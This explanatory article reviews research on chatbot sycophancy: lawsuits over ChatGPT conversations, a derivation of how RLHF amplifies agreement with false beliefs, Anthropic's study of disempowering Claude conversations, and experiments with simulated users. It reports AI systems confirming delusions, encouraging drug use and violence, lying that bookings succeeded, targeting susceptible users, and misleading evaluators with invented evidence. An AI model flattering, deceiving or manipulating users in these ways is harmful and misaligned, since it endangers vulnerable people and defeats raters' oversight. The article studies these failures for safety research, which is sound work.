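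The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Many people caught up in such conversations returned for hours every day, which would count as success on a measure of returning users. These cases show that users can approve of a chatbot while their wellbeing suffers badly, but not how often this happens. The April complaints suggest that what users chose in a trial also differed from what they wanted from a chatbot they used every day.

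### Allegations in court

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. The New York Times reports that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged Raine from telling family members, and later gave instructions for a noose. Raine died two weeks before the April update, so it cannot have caused his death. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

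Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. In *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*, Ortutay (2025) reports for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. The allegation concerns the whole model, launched in May 2024, and not only the version OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the claims.

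State governments also sued OpenAI in 2026, Florida in June and eight more states in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

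OpenAI's posts support part of this case. The company admits that it added a reward based on users' ratings, had no sycophancy test in its release process and launched the update although some testers had doubts. It describes the sycophancy as unintended and does not admit that it meant to make anyone dependent. The admissions also do not show that flattery caused a particular death. That would require evidence about the person's conversations and circumstances.

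By 1 December 2026, 33 lawsuits against OpenAI were proceeding together in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes relatives still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

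## Why training on approval can increase agreement with false beliefs

OpenAI said of its withdrawn GPT-4o update that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and that training amplified this. Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically when such amplification happens. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user's message states or implies, which excludes flattery and excessive warmth.

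### Agreement in the preference data

Their argument rests on an earlier analysis of the comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers made. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then used logistic regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features.

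The regression included all the features together, so it could estimate the effect of matching the user's beliefs when other qualities were equal. Replies that matched were more likely to win, and matching was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. The effect was modest, as no feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful replies were also more likely to win. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices held out from its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data, so the features probably captured most of what a reward model could have learned.

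However, agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined Anthropic's data and two other collections, this time also grading whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were slightly more agreeable on average in all three, but ties were the most common result, and the preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery, but a reward model trained on many conversations with users who are right may still learn to reward agreement in general, including with users who are wrong.

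Raters may also like a supportive tone more than agreement. According to *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark of social sycophancy, the preferred answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice contained more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

### From reward to behaviour

Take a finished reward model and a single prompt that contains a false belief. Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, so that the average of g is the share of answers that agree. At optimisation pressure β, the exact solution to RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(βr) / Z, so the agreeing share after training is

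E[g] = E₀[g · exp(βr)] / Z, where Z = E₀[exp(βr)]

Here E₀ is an average over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the starting share, E₀[g], gives the change:

change = (E₀[g · exp(βr)] − E₀[g] · E₀[exp(βr)]) / Z

The numerator is the definition of a covariance, so

change = Cov₀(g, exp(βr)) / Z

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and Z is always positive. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average exp(βr) than its corrections. The derivation isn't specific to agreement, so the same formula would apply to Meta AI's goodbyes, with g set to 1 for any answer that contains a goodbye.

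For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the result takes a simpler form:

change = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the false belief, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) over agreeing answers and corrections, respectively. Suppose p is 20%, and the reward r is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction.

| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
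| m₁ (agreeing answers) | 2.72 | 20.1 |
| m₀ (corrections) | 1 | 1 |
| Z = 0.2 · m₁ + 0.8 · m₀ | 1.34 | 4.82 |
| Change in agreeing share | +20 points | +63 points |
| Agreeing share after training | 40% | 83% |

Both columns use the same reward and differ only in how strongly training optimises for it. At β = 3, a chatbot that corrected the mistake 80% of the time before training endorses it more than 80% of the time afterwards.

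The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the starting model almost always corrects the belief. Shapira and colleagues infer that this effect is small for a model confident in its own knowledge. This holds when optimisation is weak, since an agreeing share of 1% would rise to just under 3% at β = 1. Confidence protects a model less as optimisation gets stronger, as the earlier example of a rare answer at β = 3 showed.

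Best-of-N follows a similar rule. The change is N times the covariance of g with U^(N−1), where U is an answer's reward percentile written as a fraction.

### How raters' choices create the reward gap

The extra point for agreement in the example was an assumption. In RLHF, that point comes from raters' choices in mixed pairs, where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, don't show how agreeing answers compare with corrections.

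Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference in a mixed pair equals the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, log(P / (1 − P)). Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias on a prompt by averaging these log-odds over mixed pairs of the starting model's answers. If the Bradley-Terry model fits and data are unlimited, this average equals the gap between the mean rewards of the two groups. If raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time in every mixed pair, the log-odds are about 1, which is the gap in the example.

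The bias favours whatever the user believes, whichever side of an issue they take. Raters may favour answers that tell a policy's supporters they are right and answers that tell its opponents the same, so a developer would not remove the bias by collecting equal numbers of prompts from both camps.

Training can make agreement rarer even when most raters lean towards it, because log-odds give great weight to rare, lopsided verdicts. For example, nine in ten agreeing answers might beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth endorses a dangerous dose of medicine and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers would then win 54% of their comparisons with corrections. But their average log-odds would be 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so they would receive a lower average reward than corrections. Very light training would therefore make agreement slightly rarer.

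However, the average reward determines the direction of change only when β is small. As β grows, exp(βr) gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers. At β = 1, the same choices would raise the agreeing share from 20% to 25%, because training nearly eliminates the dangerous answers and promotes the mildly popular ones.

Strong pressure can also work against agreement. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 5% of corrections are superb and score 3 and the rest score 0. Raters would choose the agreeing answer in about 70% of mixed pairs, and at β = 1 the agreeing share would rise from 20% to 26%. At β = 3 it would fall to 1%, because nearly all answers would be superb corrections. To predict the effect of training, a developer therefore has to look at the best-scoring answers of each kind as well as the averages.

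### Measuring reward tilt

These results assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum for every prompt. Even with unlimited data, people's choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07. They prove that this can't happen if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, average log-odds above 0.22 guarantee that the fitted reward favours agreement. Raters would reach that level by choosing the agreeing answer about 56% of the time in every mixed pair.

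The researchers call the reward advantage for agreement "reward tilt", and they measured how often it occurs on questions from factual benchmarks. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others, the user challenged the chatbot's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct any mistake. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

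Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but answers that agreed with the user's false belief scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. This proportion was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then split the prompts by whether the reward model scored agreement higher, and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement scored higher and less often on the rest, as the theory predicts. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, which made the test easier to pass. The prediction could still have failed if the reward model's preference among answers written on instruction had not carried over to answers a model gives without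 such instruction. After PPO training, the model that supplied the answers also agreed with users more often than before.

Style may explain part of the tilt towards agreement. A model told to support the user may write more warmly or confidently, and the experiment did not control for length or emotional tone. Some prompts are also poor tests of false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue.

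Evidence from a commercial system is mixed. Sharma and colleagues examined the preference model that Anthropic used for Claude 2, which it had trained on both human and AI judgements. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 more often matched its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it, and more often repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same preference model to select the best of N answers from an earlier Claude model, the selected answers repeated fewer such mistakes and agreed less often with wrong suggestions. The covariance result allows for both outcomes, since the direction of the change depends on the reward and on the answers the starting model tends to give.

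Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures social sycophancy at every released checkpoint of three training pipelines, which should help separate the effects of each stage. But the earliest stage is hard to score because only 15% to 48% of the pretrained models' answers were coherent and addressed the user's situation.

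### Rating answers to one's own questions

Raters might favour an answer that agrees with a user's false belief because it seems kinder or spares the user embarrassment, even if they do not share the belief. They might also hold the same belief and think the answer is correct.

If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person holds whatever belief the prompt sincerely expresses. Shapira and colleagues call this arrangement author coupling, and conjecture that it produces more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than independent rating does. John Schulman explained sycophancy in much the same way. If they are right, hearts, thumbs and side-by-side choices are especially risky training signals, because they all come from the person who asked.

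A made-up example shows how much the choice of raters could matter. Suppose one person in five holds a certain misconception. Given one answer that agrees with it and one that corrects it, believers choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. Independent raters would choose it 40% of the time, giving log-odds of −0.41 and a reward that favours the correction. If only people who express the misconception rate the answers, the log-odds are +1.39. If the chatbot agreed 20% of the time before training, training at β = 1 would reduce that to 14% with independent raters and raise it to 50% with raters who express the misconception.

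No controlled test has yet appeared. It would need people to rate answers to their own prompts, other people to rate the same answers, and a model trained on each set of ratings. Sharma and colleagues studied only something like the second group. They showed crowdworkers answers to messages that each stated one of 266 misconceptions. The crowdworkers had not written the messages and could not look anything up. They tended to choose a truthful explanation over a persuasive endorsement of the mistake, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

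The closest newer evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who use three collections of ratings from different groups of people. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to hold conversations and rate the replies. In Chatbot Arena, now LM Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment contains choices by paid annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

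| User's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the last row, the difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment seems to support the conjecture. When users made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured answers that went along with it, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured answers that did not. But Anthropic's crowdworkers also wrote their own messages, and their gap was only 3.4 points. That figure would fit the conjecture if they didn't believe what they typed, but nobody recorded whether they did. The collections also differ in their participants, instructions, topics and answering models.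 The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, so some figures may be imprecise.

Community Alignment is not purely independent rating either. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the collection, explains that the 3,603 annotators first rated answers to set prompts and then answers to their own prompts. Comparing the two parts would be an easy first test of the conjecture because the same people rated both.

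People seem to mark down an assistant that disagrees with them in their own chats. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned nearly 400 people to one of four versions of a chatbot, which they used to discuss policy questions or work on emails. The version instructed to put accuracy above agreement received lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than the other three. In separate tests, it was the most reliable under pressure, answering 81.9% of factual questions correctly after repeated challenges, compared with 59.6% for the default version. The two deliberately sycophantic versions earned no better ratings than the default. The study can't show whether outsiders would have been more tolerant of disagreement, because nobody else rated the same conversations.

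### A penalty for agreement

A developer who can't remove the bias from the ratings can try to cancel it in the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. To hold the agreeing share at its starting level, the penalty must make the average of exp(βr) equal in the two groups:

exp(−βλ) · m₁ = m₀, so λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)

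If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training will not increase agreement and the penalty is zero. In the 20% example, m₁ is exp(β) and m₀ is 1, so λ is 1 for any β. The penalty cancels the extra point that agreement earned, so all answers have a reward of 0 and the share of agreeing answers stays at 20%. A penalty of 2 would cut that share to about 8% at β = 1.

This penalty also changes the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible. It produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy, among all those that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model. The penalty shifts probability from agreeing answers to corrections but leaves the relative odds within each group as RLHF set them, so a preference for clear corrections over muddled ones remains. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical at scale, so the researchers also derive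 a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This prevents agreement from increasing on average, but not necessarily on every prompt.

They analyse the penalty theoretically, but others have tried similar penalties. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a simple classifier to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations and subtracted its score from the reward. They then asked a chatbot to comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. With the ordinary reward, best-of-N made the comments depend more on the user's opinion as N grew, but with the penalty they depended on it less.

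Penalising sycophancy during training can also reduce it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) scored candidate answers on a long list of behaviours, then fine-tuned three open models on the highest-scoring ones. As they increased the penalty for sycophancy, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user liked it. This was true even when the models rated arguments, though the training texts were all poems and mathematical solutions. Some dependence remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic of two answers the lower sycophancy score.

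The main difficulty with any such penalty is reliably detecting when an answer endorses a false belief. An answer can endorse a belief through what it stresses or omits, without saying that the user is right. The developer must also know that the belief is false, or training will discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built considers both whether the answer endorses the belief and whether the belief is false, and it matched human judgements in about 92% of nearly 400 test cases.

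A detector error rate that is tolerable in a test can be serious in training, because training reinforces the agreeing answers that the detector misses. Suppose that in the 20% example the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten. With a penalty of 1, the agreeing share rises only to 23% at β = 1. At β = 3 it reaches 42%, and the detector misses more than two-thirds of those agreeing answers. Steven Adler warned of the same problem after the GPT-4o rollback, saying that a model might merely learn to be sycophantic in less obvious ways.

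Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from written rules or AI judges, which might avoid human raters' biases. But AI judges can also reward sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 rank answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, and the reward they fitted to its rankings still favoured sycophantic answers. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS was the judge, the fitted reward penalised them.

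The wording of grading criteria can also encourage inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy. For each value, they trained one small Llama model on these criteria and another on criteria that emphasised the opposite value. Models trained towards the chosen values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards the opposite values. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

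## What users approve of and what serves them: Claude ratings and simulated users

A developer can check a chatbot's factual answers, but advice on whether to leave a partner is harder to check. The user may like the advice at first and think it was a mistake a month later, and a rating given at the end of the chat records only the first reaction.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured how often conversations with Claude put users' own judgement at risk, and whether users liked those conversations. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic led both this work and the 2023 study of sycophancy in crowdworkers' choices.

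### Handing judgement to a chatbot

The paper treats people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about a situation are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. Chat transcripts rarely reveal what somebody values, so the researchers mainly graded each conversation's potential for disempowerment, whether or not any occurred. The table lists the three risks and their frequencies from Anthropic's summary of the study.

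| Risk | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot validates a questionable belief (1 in 245 conversations) | It confirms a delusion, such as a government plot, or invents information (1 in 1,300) |
| Value judgements handed over | The user regularly asks the chatbot to rule on right and wrong (1 in 210) | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to it (1 in 2,100) |
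| Actions handed over | The user regularly leaves some significant decisions to the chatbot (1 in 113) | The user does this with many decisions across their life (1 in 6,000) |

The sample was 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human grader's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a "moderate" grade counts as agreeing with a "severe" one. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

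About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least one moderate or severe risk, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software, the most common topic. Severe cases were rarer, but if a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for distorted beliefs would mean about 76,000 such conversations.

In some severe cases, users believed that colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude replied that this was "CONFIRMED". In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word. Users mostly asked for this kind of help, and Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude obliges.

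The researchers also looked for signs that the risk had become real. In about one conversation in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In about one in 5,600, the user had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it. People who had sent messages that Claude drafted wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These counts are probably too low, because someone whose message backfires may never return to the same chat to say so.

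### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Sharma and colleagues graded 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up. For each of the three risks, the share was higher among conversations graded moderate or severe. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it is not merely a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

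This shows which conversations people liked, but not why. They might have liked a more cautious reply to the same message just as much, but nobody showed them one. The grade also covers the whole conversation, while the user may have given a thumbs-up because of one good paragraph.

Timing could explain part of the difference too. The share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Risky conversations also became more common over that period, especially after May 2025, for reasons the researchers could not determine. From June 2025 onwards, about 83% of all ratings were positive, so a type of conversation that occurred only in those months would score about 3 points above the overall rate even if users were indifferent to the risk. The published comparison uses the overall rate instead of comparing conversations from the same month.

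Ratings were well below the overall rate when users showed signs that they had acted against their values or adopted judgements not their own. Anthropic presents this as a reversal in which users approve at first and disapprove once they have acted. But the grading instructions counted an action only if the user regretted it and connected it to the chatbot. Someone who sent a message Claude had written and was happy with the result would not appear in this group, so low ratings were almost guaranteed.

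Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs up than average. They did not know that anything was wrong, so they had no reason to complain.

A company that trained on these user ratings would be rewarding a set of replies in which risky ones were somewhat over-represented. The study does not show that Anthropic did this, or that such training caused Claude's behaviour. Claude could have picked up the habit of validating people from its pretraining text or from annotators.

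Sharma and colleagues also suggest a less troubling explanation, that the ratings reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They do not count deference as disempowering if it fits the person's values. A patient who follows a doctor's advice without studying the evidence may be doing what they want. If many Claude users are in that position, their thumbs up accurately reflects what they want from a chatbot. The researchers cannot tell from transcripts whether a wish to defer is considered or momentary, which is one reason they recommend interviewing users.

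### A reward model with no clear preference

Anthropic's reward models might still have discouraged risky replies, whatever users thought of those replies. To test this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a risky reply. They kept the 360 conversations that most reliably drew risky replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 when it was instructed to validate users and tell them what to do.

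Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of the 360, and Opus judged whether each reply supported disempowerment. The researchers applied best-of-N with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For comparison, they used two artificial reward models, one that always chose a safe reply if there was one and another that always chose a risky one.

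As N grew, the ordinary reward model barely changed the share of risky replies. Under the covariance formula for best-of-N, this means that risk had almost no overall relationship with a reply's chance of ranking first. Strong preferences in opposite directions can still average out to nearly zero. In one example, a person with a report due at five has not eaten by one o'clock and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". A reply that ordered them to eat, rest and then work for 45 minutes scored 0.84. Another reply gave much the same advice but left the decision to them, and scored −0.14. If these are Bradley-Terry scores, the gap implies that people would choose the first reply about 73% of the time.

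Many people would also prefer the reply that the reward model scored higher. Clear instructions may help somebody who is hungry and overwhelmed, and asking them what feels more doable could irritate them. In the other published pairs, too, the two replies give similar advice and differ mainly in how firmly they put it. The test therefore measures whether the reward model gives higher scores to replies that hand decisions back to users, which is only loosely related to whether a reply does harm. The judge also sometimes gave similar replies different verdicts.

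Users' thumbs ratings favoured risky replies and the reward model did not, but optimising against the reward model would not make such replies rarer. A developer who wants fewer of them would have to reward chatbots specifically for avoiding them, as Sharma and colleagues recommend.

### Training on simulated approval

Testing whether approval causes harmful behaviour requires an experiment in which approval is the reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran one in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, five months before OpenAI's sycophantic update. They used simulated users because exposing real people to the resulting models could have been unethical and expensive.

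The chatbot was the smallest Llama 3, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. The retrained chatbot then talked to more simulated users, and the cycle continued until ratings stopped rising. The researchers ran this process in four settings.

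| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error, which they could not see | To claim that the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A conversation after which they tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
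| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment cannot show how often real people reward the same things. They also concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiment does show that this kind of feedback produced dangerous behaviour even though the starting model had been through safety training.

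### A susceptible 2%

Most people who tell a chatbot about a relapse would not approve if it encouraged the habit. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population of simulated users. Some had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged a harmful habit. The rest were independent and preferred sound advice.

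Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. In one published pair of replies, the two users' situations were almost identical apart from their character traits. The result also held when the backgrounds did not say that susceptible users were gullible.

Being rare did not protect this group. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement earns a reward of 1 from them and −1 from everyone else. A chatbot that treated all users alike would average −0.96 by encouraging them, and would learn not to. But the optimal policy in RLHF is worked out separately for each prompt, and the prompt includes whatever the user has revealed about themselves. For a susceptible user's prompt, encouragement earns 1 whether such users make up 2% of the population or half of it. If they are rarer,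 the chatbot just has fewer examples to learn from.

By coincidence, about 2% of the Claude conversations in *Who's in Charge?* showed moderate or severe signs of vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major life disruption. This suggests that a group of this size is realistic, but it is not an estimate of how many real users a chatbot could exploit, because vulnerable people do not necessarily reward harmful replies. An A/B test could easily miss harm to a group this small, as with the few ChatGPT users who showed signs of psychosis.

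Annotators are harder to target this way. A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. Williams and colleagues note an exception for annotators who hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. They also point out that a chatbot with a memory of past conversations can draw on more information.

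### Safeguards that did not hold

The researchers first tried adding ordinary safety data to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the data.

They then had GPT-4o mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often helped, but none was reliably best. In the therapy and political settings, a filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful, apparently by learning from the borderline cases that remained.

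In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user would eventually discover a false booking, but one who gave up the trip might never suspect that the booking tool had failed.

Training often left scores on standard published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the starting model's. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the chatbot still encouraged harmful habits in the therapy setting. A benchmark can't measure how a chatbot treats susceptible users if none of its prompts resemble theirs. Language models that read conversations like those used in training, which only the developer has access to, could recognise blatant harm but often missed subtler harm.

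Evidence suggests that human ratings would not expose the problem either. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. The experiment shows that people can approve of advice that works against them, but it does not show that training on approval would produce such advice, because these advisers were following instructions.

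### Convincing answers and missing stories

Raters can also approve of wrong answers when they are trying to be accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people more for correct judgements of a model's answers. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each question about a long story, and ten students had ten minutes for each computer program. After the model was trained with RLHF, evaluators accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, though the answers were hardly more accurate. In one version of the experiment, on story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. The corresponding increase for programs was 18 percentage points. The trained model invented supporting evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed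 the evaluators' own tests.

Micah Carroll, who had co-led the simulated-user study, later examined the code with Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) reports the serious flaws they found. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before passing them to the model. They estimate that this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the text. The reward model received none of the story. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound convincing but can hardly learn to answer correctly.

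The critics gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the shortened stories but made the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text mattered a lot. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not rerun the human evaluation, so the findings on programs could still hold.

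Wen and colleagues reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts and that human raters don't have time to read a long source for every answer. The point about raters is fair, and it applies even more to users. But Wen and colleagues had presented their method as ordinary RLHF, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it has no means of answering.

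The story experiments therefore support the narrower conclusion that RLHF can teach persuasion if neither the model nor the reward model has enough information to recognise the right answer. The critics do not dispute that human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they write that misleading behaviour has already occurred in deployed systems that companies optimised for user feedback.

### Ratings with hindsight

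*Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimised for well-being, puts much of the blame on single-session ratings. These are easy to collect, but they favour replies that make someone feel better immediately. An alternative is to ask users again after they have seen how the advice turned out.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why the delay matters. A user who rates advice at the end of a chat is predicting whether it will serve them, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chatbot falsely says that one model has it, the customer leaves happy and later finds out. If it tells the truth, the customer leaves disappointed but with their money. Writing U for the benefit to the customer, the two kinds of rating correspond roughly to

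immediate rating: E[U], given what the customer believes after the chat

hindsight rating: E[U], given what is true of the product

The chatbot can raise the immediate rating by changing the customer's beliefs, but it can raise the hindsight rating only by helping them make a better choice.

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice is hard to justify, so the researchers simulated them. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product, learned whether it met the requirement and only then rated the service. The simulated outcome must not depend on what the chatbot said, or training could reward the chatbot for distorting the outcome too. During training on immediate ratings, simulated customers grew more satisfied while their actual benefit fell below zero. With hindsight ratings, both rose.

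The team then tested both chatbots on 200 people, who shopped for products and could learn their features only by asking the chatbot. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The benefit score was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
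|---|---|---|
| Rating after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

As the first row shows, participants liked the two chatbots almost equally at the time, although one left the average customer worse off than if they had bought nothing. An ordinary satisfaction survey would have revealed little of this difference.

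Hindsight training also improved results on other tasks. On a set of hallucination tests, it raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings left the score at 0.43. Hindsight training reduced sycophancy slightly.

Shopping suits hindsight ratings because the outcome is quick and clear. Even there, people who bought nothing learned nothing further, so a customer whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a purchase could not give it a lower rating. For the same reason, hindsight ratings could fail to penalise the booking chatbot that discouraged travel. Personal advice is harder to judge, because no simulation can establish with much confidence whether a couple should have stayed together. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs and remained content are a harder problem still, since a later rating helps only if the person has discovered the mistake by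 then. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated situations will need more than a single simulated outcome.

Developers can also use delayed outcomes from real life, but the ones they can easily record may be poor measures of benefit. Ash, the mental health chatbot, learns partly from whether users return, which is easy to record. Zhu and colleagues explain that they could not measure changes in depression symptoms at the same scale, because questionnaires are a burden and the people who stop answering may differ from those who continue.

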